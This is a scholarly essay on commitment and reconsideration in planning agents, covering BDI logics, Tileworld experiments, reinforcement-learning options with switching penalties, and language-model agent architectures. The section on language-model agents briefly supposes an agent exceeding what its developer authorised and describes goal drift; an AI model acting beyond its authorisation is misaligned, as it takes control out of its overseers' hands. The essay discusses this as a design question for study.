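Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and bold when it carries on regardless. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. She goes to fix a dead screen and brings a new picture tube, intending to replace the old one.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | reconsiders and turns it up | yes, this saves an expensive tube |
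| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | reconsiders and repairs it | no, the thinking costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | reconsiders and replaces it anyway | no, she has thought for nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than hers | carries on | yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better than hers and easy to compare | carries on | no, a moment's thought would have paid |
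| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would hold up other work | carries on | yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube, though she would have chosen the better one if she had thought about it. Bratman and colleagues say this doesn't count against her design, because the better tube would not have been worth the combined effort of thinking and switching.

No override can avoid every mistake in the table. Making Rosie reconsider less often spares her useless deliberation but causes her to miss more good opportunities, and making her reconsider more often has the opposite effect. An override that reopened a decision only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would already have to identify the better option, so Rosie could adopt it without deliberating. Cariani similarly argues that no test for reconsideration that takes little computation can perfectly predict the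 outcome of deliberation, because deliberation would then be unnecessary.

Any agent that saves time by not reconsidering its intentions will sometimes stick to a plan it should have dropped. This makes commitment look more like a tradeoff than a virtue, since the designer accepts some errors in exchange for speed. For a robot that repairs screens, commitment may be nothing more than this tradeoff.

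### When the agent may let go

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) defined commitment in formal logic, in an account that *Intention as Commitment toward Time* credits with shaping much of the later research on BDI agents. Their central notion is a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if three things hold:

GOAL(later *p*) ∧ BEL(not *p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*p*) or BEL(never *p*), not GOAL(later *p*)].

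An agent's goal that *p* will come true later is persistent if the agent believes that *p* is not true yet and will not give up the goal before coming to believe either that *p* is true or that it never will be. An intention to act is a persistent goal of having done the action in the belief that one was about to do it.

If *p* is "the neighbour has the medicine from the robot", these conditions are too strict. When the neighbour calls to say that she has found some pills, the robot has neither delivered the medicine nor learned that it can't, so it has to keep trying. Cohen and Levesque therefore allow a goal to depend on a further condition *q*, so that the agent may also give up the goal if it comes to believe that *q* is false. If *q* is "the neighbour still needs the medicine", the robot may give up the goal after her call.

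This extra clause makes the definition too broad. Suppose *q* is "delivering scores better than anything else I could do now". The robot can then drop the delivery as soon as another chapter would score higher and still satisfy the definition. An ordinary maximiser that rechecks its options at every step would count as committed. The definition therefore separates commitment from maximisation only if the designer restricts what *q* can be, and it does not specify how often the robot should check whether *q* is still true.

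Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who developed another logic for BDI agents, distinguished three commitment strategies in 1991:

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible |
| open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer among its goals |

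If the lift breaks down and a locked door blocks the stairs, a blind robot keeps trying to deliver, while a single-minded one stops. If the neighbour cancels, the single-minded robot still brings her the medicine, because delivery is still possible. An open-minded robot stops if her call removes the delivery from its goals. But the user's requests could distract it in the same way, by removing the delivery from its goals.

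Rao and Georgeff also show that such a system can derive its intentions from payoffs and probabilities. In their example, a politician is sure of keeping his seat in the House of Representatives, which has a payoff of 200, but could run for the Senate, with a payoff of 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. If his chance of winning is *w*, running is worth 300*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 + 200*w* on average, so he should run if *w* is above one half. The model represents his possible futures as branching paths, and his intention keeps only the branches he chose through deliberation. Maximising expected value creates the intention, and the commitment strategy then determines how long it lasts. Since one design includes both, choosing between BDI and reward does not require choosing between values and plans.

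Storing an intention is not enough to make an agent reliable. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* describes three versions of a household robot, Bobby, that all record their tasks but manage their time badly. The first always turns to its newest order, so it abandons a trip to buy beer when someone asks it to clean. The second queues its orders but leaves each until the last moment, and an open bridge delays it until the shop has closed. The third schedules its tasks but can't reschedule them. It starts a three-hour clean at noon and misses the shopping it was supposed to do at two. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* makes the related point that having a lasting intention doesn't settle when the agent should act on it, wait or ask.

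### Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated world that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built to measure how much commitment is worth. An agent moves around a grid, one square at a time, and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, and obstacles block some routes. The experimenter can change both the agent and the world to test whether the best reasoning strategy depends on the environment. Cariani notes that Pollack and Ringuette meant the grid to stand for an office in which a robot delivers messages.

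Their agent used the IRMA design. In one version it compared holes by

value = score / (distance to the hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs).

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 10 points that is four steps away and needs one tile, which lies three steps from the hole. The hole's value is 10/(4 + 6) = 1. Then a second hole, worth 12 points, appears. It is also four steps away but needs two tiles, each five steps from it. Its value is 12/(4 + 20) = 0.5, so the agent should keep heading for the first hole.

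To avoid this calculation, the agent first applies a simpler test. It reconsiders only if the new hole is worth over *v* points more than the present one. With *v* = 1, the difference of 2 makes the agent reconsider, only to keep its current plan. With *v* = 3, it keeps the plan without reconsidering. But it would also ignore a 12-point hole right beside it, even with a tile next to the hole, because the test leaves out distance.

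Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, ran experiments in a simplified version of this world. They gave the agents a schedule for reconsidering instead of a filter. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, a bold agent only when it had finished its current plan, and others at intervals in between. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

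A simple calculation shows why the rate of change and the cost of planning matter together. Suppose every hole is eight steps away when the agent chooses it. A fraction *q* of the holes vanish before the agent arrives, on average when it is halfway there. The bold agent notices only at the end, so every attempt takes it 8 units of time. The cautious agent spends an extra *c* units on thinking at each step, but gives up as soon as a hole vanishes. Its attempts take 8(1 + *c*) when the hole lasts and 4(1 + *c*) when it doesn't, which averages

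8(1 + *c*)(1 − *q*/2).

The cautious agent fills more holes in the same time if this is less than 8, which is the case when *q* is greater than 2*c*/(1 + *c*). If thinking at each step takes a quarter as long as walking, caution pays once more than 40 per cent of the holes vanish. If it takes half as long, the figure rises to 67 per cent, and if it takes as long as the step itself, caution never pays. If thinking is free, caution pays whenever any holes vanish at all. (The calculation flatters the cautious agent a little, since its slower progress would give holes more time to vanish.)

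An agent that can tell immediately whether its hole is still there, and reconsiders only when it isn't, would do better than both. Its attempts take 8(1 − *q*/2) on average, with nothing added for thinking. Cariani likewise expects a filter that responds to relevant changes to do better than any timetable, because the passing of time is a poor sign that a plan has gone wrong. He also prefers to call agents that never change their plans "stubborn" rather than "bold".

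The Tileworld results support Bratman's claim that persistence can benefit an agent when thinking is slow. They are weaker evidence about promises, because nobody in Tileworld relies on the agent to fill a particular hole. An agent that ignores a better hole does so only to score more in the long run.

### Choosing when to think

A fixed degree of boldness suits only some environments, so Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge looked for agents that could decide for themselves when to reconsider. They treated deliberation as an action whose expected benefit must be weighed against the time it takes. The robot should reconsider if the chance that it will change its mind, multiplied by the gain from changing it, exceeds the value of the lost time. If the chance is 5 per cent, the gain is 3 and the lost time is worth 0.4, reconsidering has a net value of 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25, so the robot should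 carry on.

Working out these numbers takes time as well, and the agent could go on to ask whether it should spend that time. To avoid this regress, it has to use a rough estimate. Cariani describes one that Schut and Wooldridge tried with colleagues in Tileworld. The agent compares its distance from the hole it is heading for with

average distance to a square on the board / number of new holes since it last deliberated.

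If the second figure is larger, the agent carries on, and otherwise it reconsiders. Suppose its hole is three steps away and the average distance is ten. With two new holes the second figure is 5, so the agent carries on. With four it is 2.5, so the agent reconsiders. Another version uses a partially observable MDP, a decision model for agents that can't see the full state of the world.

Cariani doubts that the simpler rule estimates the value of deliberation, since it ignores how many points the new holes are worth and how close they are. He also doubts that it counts as reasoning about reasoning, because the agent only runs a quick test on its surroundings. His own proposal also uses a quick test. An agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks valuable enough on one dimension, which the agent can assess with almost no effort. For example, the care robot could listen for a cry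 of pain without working out what helping would involve.

These policies narrow the dispute between reward and planning. If thinking is an action and delay reduces reward, an agent can choose when to reconsider by the same standard it uses for everything else, so nothing has to override its reward. The agent still needs a way to estimate the benefit of thinking before it has thought, but that estimate could be part of its policy.

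Bratman comes close to granting this for machines. He conjectures that a two-tier consequentialism may suit the design of a planner with limited resources. On this view, the designer judges habits of reconsideration by their results, and judges each decision to reconsider by whether it follows from good habits. He defends a more restricted view for reflective people. So a designer could accept his theory, choose a robot's override purely by how well the robot performs with it, and still hold that performance doesn't fully explain when a person should stand by a decision.

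### Agents built on language models

Many current agents use a language model to choose their next step and ordinary software to store information, run tools and handle errors. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, applies the BDI scheme to these agents. An intention becomes an active plan with its queue of tool calls, and commitment becomes a guarded sequence of steps. The software checks each step and continues unless something such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too high a risk triggers reconsideration. This is very close to IRMA's filter and override. Nowaczyk recommends this design but does not measure how much more reliable it makes an agent.

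Many designers leave out explicit structures for intentions. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) worry about "eliminativism", their term for developers' growing tendency to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary because the machine-learning model performs well without them. They think this does little harm in simple systems but makes complex ones harder to engineer. Their complaint is about how well people can build and understand agents, so it could be correct even if an agent without explicit intentions behaved just as well.

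*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten historical architectures with eight general software frameworks and forty-two more specialised systems to see how much of the older designs has survived. It covers material published up to July 2026. The general frameworks can save an agent's state, pause the agent, request approval and resume. But saving a task is not commitment in the BDI sense, which also requires a rule for when the agent should keep the task and when it may drop it.

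Some research prototypes do have such rules. Fan and Lan describe hybrid systems in which a language model works inside a controller with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Cognitive Control Architecture keeps a graph of what the agent is meant to do, detects deviations from it and selects a response. Devil's Advocate checks its actions against its plan and backtracks if necessary. However, it works mainly through prompts and has no lasting record of an intention that controls what happens next.

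Fan and Lan did not find a general mechanism that covers the whole life of a commitment. Such a mechanism would determine when an agent should continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend or abandon a goal, and would let the agent change its method without quietly changing the goal. They present this result cautiously because one person did the coding, the codes are provisional, and the sample does not include every system.

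They also point to research on two opposite failures in language-model agents. In goal drift, the agent loses track of its original objective during a long task. In premature commitment, it settles too early on an approach that is consistent but wrong. These failures resemble the mistakes in Rosie's table, except that Rosie drops a plan after weighing it against another, while an agent that drifts may never have decided to give up its goal. A better rule for reconsidering won't help an agent that has forgotten what it was doing, so drift is a reason to keep the goal somewhere the model's later output can't overwrite.

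Fan and Lan propose to test a design of this kind, in which the language model would only suggest the next step and a separate governor would store the goal and decide whether to allow the step. They would compare it with existing systems that use the same model, tools and budget, and measure cost and interruptions as well as success. The governor could fail by keeping goals that no longer matter, switching back and forth or stopping too soon. They would also consider the idea unsupported if a simpler mechanism did equally well. Their review compares how systems work but does not pool performance measurements, so it gives no figure for how often agents lose their goals or how much a governor would help.

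If a language-model agent without a governor goes beyond what its developer has authorised, we cannot infer from that failure which account of commitment is right. Someone who favours reward could say that training penalised such behaviour too lightly, while someone who favours a separate component could blame the lack of a governor. To decide between them, we would need to know whether a better reward or a governor would have fixed the problem, and how much either change would have impaired the agent's other abilities.

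### Does usefulness show necessity?

Agents can't weigh everything, so they do better if they avoid reopening most decisions. The case for storing intentions is that a protected store helps them do this. But if something else would save as much thinking, this argument doesn't show that agents need the store.

According to Cariani, Pollack and Ringuette accepted that a separate filter to protect intentions from reconsideration may be redundant where deliberation is very simple. A robot that can compare the lift, the stairs and another chapter in a thousandth of a second loses nothing by doing so each time the user speaks.

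A designer can also compute a policy in advance that gives the agent an action for every state. If the state includes the flag that records a promise, the robot at ten to five only has to look up what to do, so it has no deliberation to cut short. Computing such a policy is difficult because the number of states grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world give about a million possible states, and forty give about a trillion. A learner doesn't have to list them all, though. Whether it can acquire persistence from reward alone depends on how well it generalises.

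Cariani's best examples are tasks where neither solution looks realistic, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation or how to finish a half-written script. Nobody can list the options beforehand, and weighing even one of them may take a long time. I think an agent in this position needs a way to choose what to consider that takes less effort than considering it. But that doesn't show it needs a separate component, because the same neural network that evaluates options could also determine which ones come up.

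When the agent selects its options by its earlier intentions, its later steps fit the earlier ones. The robot charges only as much as the trip requires and leaves the lift free until ten to five because it expects to carry out the rest of the plan. If it instead selected options by whatever it noticed last, such as a noise in the room, much of this preparation would be wasted.

Storing an intention differs from protecting it from reconsideration, and the case for protection is narrower. If thinking takes no time or other resources and the agent's later judgement is at least as good as its earlier one, reopening a decision can't make it worse off by its own standards, leaving aside how other people might respond, because it can still decide to carry on. Protection helps if thinking is slow, as in Tileworld, or if the later judgement is distorted, as when Ainslie's hyperbolic discounter reaches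 the day of the smaller reward. An agent with a fast processor and a constant discount rate has neither problem.

A filter can nevertheless change what an agent does even when its reward stays the same. In the earlier example, the robot kept reading because another chapter was rated 4, despite the penalty of 5 for breaking its promise. If its override ignores requests for chapters, the robot delivers the medicine without making the comparison. The designer could get the same behaviour without a filter by raising the penalty above 6, which is the rating plus the 2 points the robot loses by making the trip. She can choose that penalty only because she knows the rating. If she doesn't know how high the ratings might go, she can't be sure any penalty is large enough, whereas the filter works without an estimate. The filter stops working if she lets sufficiently high ratings trigger the override,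 because the robot then weighs the chapter against the promise.

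## Can a reinforcement learner acquire commitment without a separate planner?

A designer has to write IRMA's filter and override by hand. A reinforcement learner might instead learn from its rewards when to persist and when to change course, and persistence would then be part of its policy. But an agent that makes a new choice at every step has no ongoing action to continue, so it first needs actions that last longer than one step.

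### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such actions options. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option;
- an internal policy, which picks the agent's actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches.

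In one of their examples, which would suit the care robot, a robot can start the option of docking with its charger wherever the charger is in sight. The internal policy steers the robot to the charger, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step. In a scheme known as call-and-return, a higher-level policy chooses an option, lets it run until it ends, and then chooses again.

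While an option runs, the agent's behaviour depends on both the state of the world and which option it is running. Suppose the robot is in the corridor between the charger and the lift. It turns left if it is running "go to the charger" and right if it is running "deliver the medicine", even if its sensors detect the same things in both cases. The agent therefore has to remember which option it is running. An option in progress is like a stored intention in this respect, but the agent can learn from reward both how to carry it out and when to choose it.

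### Interrupting an option

Under call-and-return, the robot would finish docking even if a better choice became available on the way. Sutton and colleagues consider an agent that may stop early. In each state *s*, it compares *Q*(*s*, *o*), the expected return from continuing option *o* to its end, with *V*(*s*), the expected return from choosing again now. If the user has just dropped his glasses, so that docking is worth 6 and choosing again is worth 7, the robot turns back.

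Sutton and colleagues prove that, with a fixed set of options, interrupting whenever *Q* is less than *V* never lowers the expected return from any state. It raises the return wherever the agent has some chance of reaching a state in which it will interrupt. If the agent can interrupt only the option it is about to start, and follows the old rules after that, its return changes only when it interrupts, and then it exchanges *Q* for a larger *V*. The same reasoning applies to every later option, so letting the agent interrupt all of them can't lower the return either.

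In one example, an agent crosses an open space in tiny steps, losing 1 point per step, and its options are to walk straight to one of seven landmarks. The best route takes 600 steps if the agent finishes every option, but only 474 if it can interrupt options early and cut corners. The best possible path, which ignores the landmarks, takes 425. Interruption saves a larger share of the steps in a second example, where a controller has to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at 1 and the other brings it to rest at 2. If the controller finishes the first option, it has to slow the mass almost to a halt midway and takes over 200 steps, compared with 121 if it interrupts that option.

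An agent that makes this comparison at every step is never bound by an option for more than one step. Its options can still be useful, because values may be much quicker to compute over long stretches than over single steps. Sutton and colleagues' agent therefore gets the computational benefit of long actions without committing to finish them. This weakens the argument that an agent must keep to its plans to plan efficiently.

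However, the theorem counts only reward from the environment and ignores the computation needed to compare *Q* with *V*. Sutton and colleagues say that the comparison takes almost no extra computation, since the agent has already calculated the values. But an agent that first had to simulate both courses of action, as the care robot did when it stopped for forty seconds, could lose more by comparing them than it gained by switching.

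### Why learned options shrink

The designer supplies the options in these examples. If the agent learns the termination conditions too, the same comparison of *Q* and *V* works against persistence. In the option-critic, a learning method that Bacon, Harb and Precup published in 2017, the agent adjusts β according to the option's advantage,

*A*(*s*, *o*) = *Q*(*s*, *o*) − *V*(*s*).

A positive advantage makes the option less likely to end in that state, and a negative one makes it more likely to end.

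If the higher-level policy always picks the best option, *V*(*s*) equals the value of the best option in that state. The option in progress can match this value but never exceed it, so its advantage is zero or negative. Learning therefore often raises β, the probability of ending the option, and never lowers it. (A policy that sometimes picks options at random has a slightly lower *V*, which gives the best option a small positive advantage.) Errors in the estimated values can briefly make the best option look second best, which raises β for that option too. Options tend to shrink until each lasts one step, and the agent then chooses again at every step.

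*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with options and similar hierarchies, describes a second way in which learned options degenerate. The agent may run a single option through every episode and so never make a higher-level choice. Neither outcome necessarily reduces reward, because single-step actions are enough to achieve the highest possible return in any MDP, so persistence will survive learning only if something makes it advantageous.

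### A price on changing course

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, made it pay by charging the agent for each new choice of option. They began with a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping its total deliberation below a limit. Because that problem is expensive to solve, they replaced the limit with a fixed price η. The agent then maximises

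*J* = E[Σ γ^*t* (*r*ₜ − η*c*ₜ)],

where *r*ₜ is the ordinary reward at step *t*, and *c*ₜ is the deliberation cost, which is 1 when the agent ends its option and 0 when it continues. (Their own version uses the probability of ending and an extra factor of γ.) This is still a single scalar reward. It is also Markov, provided that the state includes the option in progress.

The rule for learning β includes η as a margin. The agent now becomes more likely to end an option only where *A*(*s*, *o*) + η is negative, meaning that choosing again is better by more than η. With η = 2, the robot keeps docking when docking is worth 6 and choosing again is worth 7. If the user falls and choosing again is worth 20, the robot turns back.

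The deliberation cost also directly favours long options. Harb and colleagues calculate that an option that continues with probability κ at each step has an average deliberation cost of (1 − γκ)η per step. With γ = 0.99, this average is η for an option that always ends after one step (κ = 0) and about 0.11η for an option with κ = 0.9.

They tested the method on four Atari games, with penalties from 0 to 0.03. Without a penalty, the probability of ending an option quickly rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted a single step. As they raised the penalty, the average probability fell, though the amount varied between games because a given penalty matters less where rewards are large. In Amidar, where the player moves around a grid of paths, the agent with a penalty learned, without being told, to keep the same option along the straight sections and end it mainly at intersections.

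| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| options, η = 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| options, η = 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| options, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| options, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| A3C, an earlier method without options | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |

A switching penalty of 0.02 improved the score in all four games, and 0.03 was worse than 0.02 in all four. These agents considered only the immediate penalty for a switch. When Harb and colleagues made the agent anticipate later switching penalties as well, the scores became erratic, and in Hero they ranged from 0 to 19,745 depending on the size of the penalty. A3C scored higher than the agent with a penalty of 0.02 in three of the games, but its published scores come from different starting positions, so the comparison is rough.

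These results are old and come from simple games, but they answer part of the question. A learner acquired persistence from one scalar reward, without a planner or a stored rule against reconsidering. However, the designer had to add a penalty for switching options that was not part of the games themselves. The agent still checked its learned termination condition at every step, but it chose a new option less often.

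The persistence produced by a switching penalty also differs from that produced by IRMA's filter. The filter drops a request for another chapter without weighing it, however good the rating, whereas an agent with a switching penalty will abandon any option for a large enough gain. That is reasonable if the agent only needs to limit computation, but it would not reassure the neighbour's daughter.

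### How often to reopen a decision

The right penalty depends on the environment, and Klissarov and colleagues note that designers still have to choose it by hand. They consider a more general solution to shrinking options an open problem. They also describe a simpler method, in which the agent checks every *k* steps whether to interrupt its option. With *k* = 1 it reconsiders at every step, and with *k* equal to the option's full length it never interrupts. For values in between, the agent has to track how many steps remain until the next check, which it can do with a counter in the state.

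A short calculation shows roughly how large *k* should be. Suppose each check costs *c*, the world changes with probability *p* per step in a way that makes the present plan wrong, and an unnoticed change costs *g* per step until the next check. Checking every *k* steps costs *c*/*k* per step. A change comes on average halfway between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for about *k*/2 steps and costs *gk*/2. Since changes arrive at a rate of *p* per step, the total cost per step is about

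*c*/*k* + *pgk*/2.

The first term falls as *k* grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*k* = √(2*c*/(*pg*)).

With *c* = 1, *p* = 0.02 and *g* = 1, the best interval is √100 = 10 steps, with a total loss of 0.2 per step. Checking every 5 or every 20 steps would raise the loss only to 0.25, so a moderate error does little harm, but checking at every step would raise it to about 1. The formula assumes that two changes seldom fall between consecutive checks, which is reasonable here because the chance of any change in ten steps is only 18 per cent.

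A learner that loses *c* reward for each check and has the counter in its state could discover this interval by maximising reward, without a separate part to forbid it from reconsidering. But the persistence would disappear if this penalty became small enough. If a faster processor reduced *c* from 1 to 0.01, the best interval would drop from ten steps to one. Upgrading the care robot's hardware would then make it less persistent, as Bratman's argument from limited time would also lead us to expect.

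Klissarov and colleagues mention that keeping to one course for a while also helps a learner explore, whether or not it saves computation. Suppose a robot that knows nothing about its building moves left or right at random at every step. It will take ten steps to the right in a row in only 1 of 1,024 attempts. If it instead picks a direction at random and keeps to it for ten steps, it will do so in half of them. Even a learner with an infinitely fast processor could gain from this persistence, although the gain would fade once it knew the building.

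They also warn that discovering good options can take more experience and computation than solving the task without them. This extra work is easier to justify if the agent will reuse its options on many tasks. Fixed options can also limit the agent. A robot with a standard routine for opening doors may fail at a door that sticks, whereas an agent that chooses each movement separately could learn to push and jiggle it.

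### Learning to wait

Harb and colleagues' agent still observes the screen while its option runs. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) train agents to commit more completely. Their agent can choose to wait for a set number of steps, during which it neither observes nor makes decisions. It can't end the wait early, so it has to learn when waiting is safe.

The agent has two objectives, doing the task well and making as few decisions as possible. Watson and colleagues give the task strict priority, so the agent should never accept worse performance in order to make fewer decisions. Their algorithm keeps separate estimates of task reward and of the number of later decisions. It first finds the actions whose expected task reward is within a small tolerance of the best, then picks the one expected to lead to the fewest later decisions. For comparison, they trained agents on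 a single reward, the task reward minus a penalty λ for each decision, which is very close to Harb and colleagues' objective.

In one cooking task, a soup takes 18 steps to cook and the agent can wait for 5 or 15 steps at a time. The agent fetches a dish while the soup cooks, waits twice for 5 steps, and serves the soup after 33 steps. Any plan with a 15-step wait would take at least 37 steps.

The same task shows why the size of the penalty matters. The 33-step plan takes 25 decisions, made up of 23 ordinary actions and two waits. A 37-step plan with one long wait would take 23 decisions. Since the agent loses 1 point for each extra step, the slower plan loses 4 points but saves 2λ in penalties, so an agent with λ above 2 would prefer it and serve the soup late. An agent with λ at 0 would have no reason to wait unless waiting helped. Watson and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0 to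 15 in each environment and kept the best result.

With the best λ, the single reward did almost exactly as well as the strict priority, both in task performance and in the amount of waiting. This fits the earlier point that in a finite MDP a suitable weighted sum can have the same best policy as a strict priority. The second standard was therefore unnecessary for producing the behaviour, but it saved the designers from searching for the weight, much as a threshold can be easier to choose than a penalty. However, algorithms for strict priorities are less mature than those for a single reward.

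Watson and colleagues also added waiting to agents that already knew their tasks. A second policy decided at each point whether to let the original agent act or to wait. In the video game Pong and a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the combined agent kept a perfect score while waiting well over half the time. In Pong, it learned in about 250,000 steps, whereas an agent that learned the game and the waiting together usually needed more than 600,000. One could call the second policy a regulating component, since it decides when the first may act, but it serves the same task and does not oppose the original agent's goals.

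Waiting was sometimes harmful. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, even short waits slowed it down. All the agents could see the complete state, including how long the soup had left to cook. Watson and colleagues do not expect the method to work well without this information, and they leave agents with memory to future work. A care robot that had put soup on the stove and gone to another room would need a record of when it had done so, just as an agent that makes a promise needs a record of it.

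### Translating between policies and intentions

A more direct way to compare learned policies with planning architectures is to translate one into the other. Simari and Parsons (2006) do this for MDP policies and the intentions of a BDI agent in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*. In their paper, an intention is a state the agent has committed to bringing about, and an intention-plan is the sequence of actions it has chosen to get there.

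One can extract a plan from a policy by starting in the present state and following the policy until the value of the states stops rising, assuming that every action has its most likely result. The last state is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the plan. For the care robot, the intention might be that the neighbour has her medicine, and the plan might be to leave the flat, take the lift and hand the medicine over.

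Simari and Parsons prove that if a BDI agent always picks the intention and the plan with the highest expected utility, its plan agrees with an optimal policy, provided both break ties the same way. They point out that choosing this way is difficult. A BDI agent normally chooses what to achieve before it works out how, so it would have to know the best intention before it knew what each one would take to achieve.

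A designer can also convert a plan into values by giving the actions on the planned path rising values, such as 1, 2 and 3, and every other action 0. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action then carries out the plan. If the lift takes the robot to the fourth floor by mistake, the plan doesn't specify what to do next, but a standard method called value iteration can supply the missing values. It spreads value outwards from the path to neighbouring states, one round at a time. After a few rounds the robot can find its way back to the path, and after enough rounds it can take the best route to its goal from wherever it is.

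Translating a policy into a plan discards what the policy would do if an action failed, because a plan covers only one path. Translating a plan into a policy captures only what the agent intends at one moment. If the robot abandons the delivery because the user has fallen, the policy built from its delivery plan is out of date.

One could try to avoid this by working out which intention the BDI agent would adopt in each state and combining the results into one policy. Simari and Parsons say that this would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. The resulting policy would also lack commitment, because it would depend only on the state of the world and ignore what the robot had set out to do. Including the current intention in the state restores commitment, just as Harb and colleagues include the option in progress. A reward maximiser can therefore reproduce an agent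 that stands by its intentions, but only if it remembers them.

The translations don't show which approach works better in practice. Simari and Parsons, in *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, compared MDP and BDI agents in Tileworld and found that the MDP agent did consistently better in small worlds but lost this advantage in worlds too large to solve exactly. This supports the view that intentions help when computation is limited. Simari and Parsons did not test current learners, which use neural networks to generalise across states they have never visited, so the result is weaker evidence about them.

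### The task due on Friday

These designs show that a machine can acquire persistence from reward, but people may acquire it differently. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026), a conference paper, argues that reinforcement learning can't explain an ordinary kind of human persistence. For example, someone has an unpleasant task to do by Friday. She can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the longer she waits, the more likely something is to prevent her from doing it at all. Psychological studies suggest that people in this position can plan to do the task early in the week and then do it.

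The paper contrasts two views of how people carry out long projects. On the proximal view, which it attributes to reinforcement-learning models in neuroscience, every decision is about what to do next, and people continue a project because the rewards that shape those decisions stay the same. On Bratman's distal view, people also decide now what to do later, and the resulting intention controls their action when the time comes.

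It considers three explanations that a defender of the proximal view could give:

1. *Revealed preference.* What people do shows what they prefer. If she does the task on Monday, it was not really costly compared with her other options.
2. *Rising risk.* She calculates that waiting will cost too much in the long run, and adopts a policy for controlling her own decisions that lets her act early.
3. *Chunking.* She simulates doing the task early and learns a successor representation, a prediction of which states tend to follow from the present one. She can then treat a whole sequence of steps as a unit.

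The paper rejects all three for the same reason. In these models, memory supplies facts and values, such as the task's Friday deadline or how last month's task went, for a decision that the agent makes on the spot. But an intention has to keep a decision in force without a fresh evaluation at each opportunity to delay, and so protect it from passing moods and temptations.

The objection to revealed preference is sound. If whatever she does counts as what she preferred, no behaviour could conflict with the theory, and the theory can't explain why she acted on Monday.

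Rising risk is a much better explanation than the paper allows, as some numbers show. Let the task cost 5 on the day she does it, and let its benefit arrive on a fixed later date, so that it is worth 16 in Monday's terms whichever day she does the task. A cost one day away counts for 0.95 of its face value. Doing the task on Monday is worth 16 − 5 = 11. If she waits until Tuesday, the cost falls to 4.75 in Monday's terms, but with probability *q* she loses the chance, and with it both the cost and the benefit. Waiting is therefore worth

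(1 − *q*)(16 − 4.75) = 11.25(1 − *q*).

This is less than 11 once *q* exceeds 0.25/11.25, or about 2.2 per cent. The best day to do the task is Friday if there is no risk, Wednesday if the daily risk is a constant 2 per cent, and Monday if it is a constant 3 per cent. If the risk rises during the week, as in the paper's example, she has even more reason not to wait until Friday. An ordinary maximiser with a constant discount rate can thus plan on Sunday to do the task on Monday, and then do it, without a special policy for controlling its own decisions.

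The effort of deciding again can extend this to smaller risks. At a 1 per cent risk, waiting a day is worth 11.14, slightly more than acting now. But if deciding again the next day takes away 0.2 in Monday's terms, waiting is worth only 10.94, and she does better to do the task now.

Chunking also explains commitment better if the chunk is an option. An agent that has started the option "do the tax return" remembers that it has, and this memory directs its next action without telling it anything new about the world. If switching options carries a penalty, the agent also resists small temptations. So the claim that memory only informs decisions may be true of the neuroscience models the paper addresses, but it is not true of reinforcement learning in general.

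These replies still don't explain two kinds of case. In the first, her preference reverses. Suppose the task has a disutility of 5 and she discounts hyperbolically, so that a disutility one day away counts for half, one two days away for a third and one three days away for a quarter. Let the risk between Monday and Tuesday be 5 per cent, and let the benefit be distant enough to treat its value as 16 throughout. On Saturday, doing the task on Monday is worth 16 − 1.67 = 14.33, and doing it on Tuesday is worth 0.95 × (16 − 1.25) = 14.01, so she plans to do it on Monday. When Monday comes, doing it is worth 11 and waiting is worth 0.95 × (16 − 2.5) = 12.83. If she does it anyway, her current valuation of the two days doesn't explain why. A penalty for switching plans would have to exceed 1.83 to keep her to the plan, which is a lot if the penalty reflects only a moment's thought. A defender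 of reward could appeal to precommitment or to the force of precedent, but would then have to show that she had a way to bind herself in advance or saw a long enough series of later choices at stake.

The other case is a dormant intention. An option takes effect as soon as the agent chooses it, but someone can decide on Monday to do a task on Thursday and spend the days between on unrelated things. A flag in the state could record the decision, and a learner could learn to act on it on Thursday. If the person reconsiders on Thursday and finds that the task is still worth doing, the flag has served only as a reminder. To support the distal view, we would need evidence that the earlier decision itself keeps the person from reconsidering.

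An experiment could test whether people persist only to save the effort of rethinking by varying how hard it is to rethink. If so, they should switch more readily when the experimenter shows them the value of each option and lets them change course with one click. If they persist just as much, a deliberation cost is a poor explanation.

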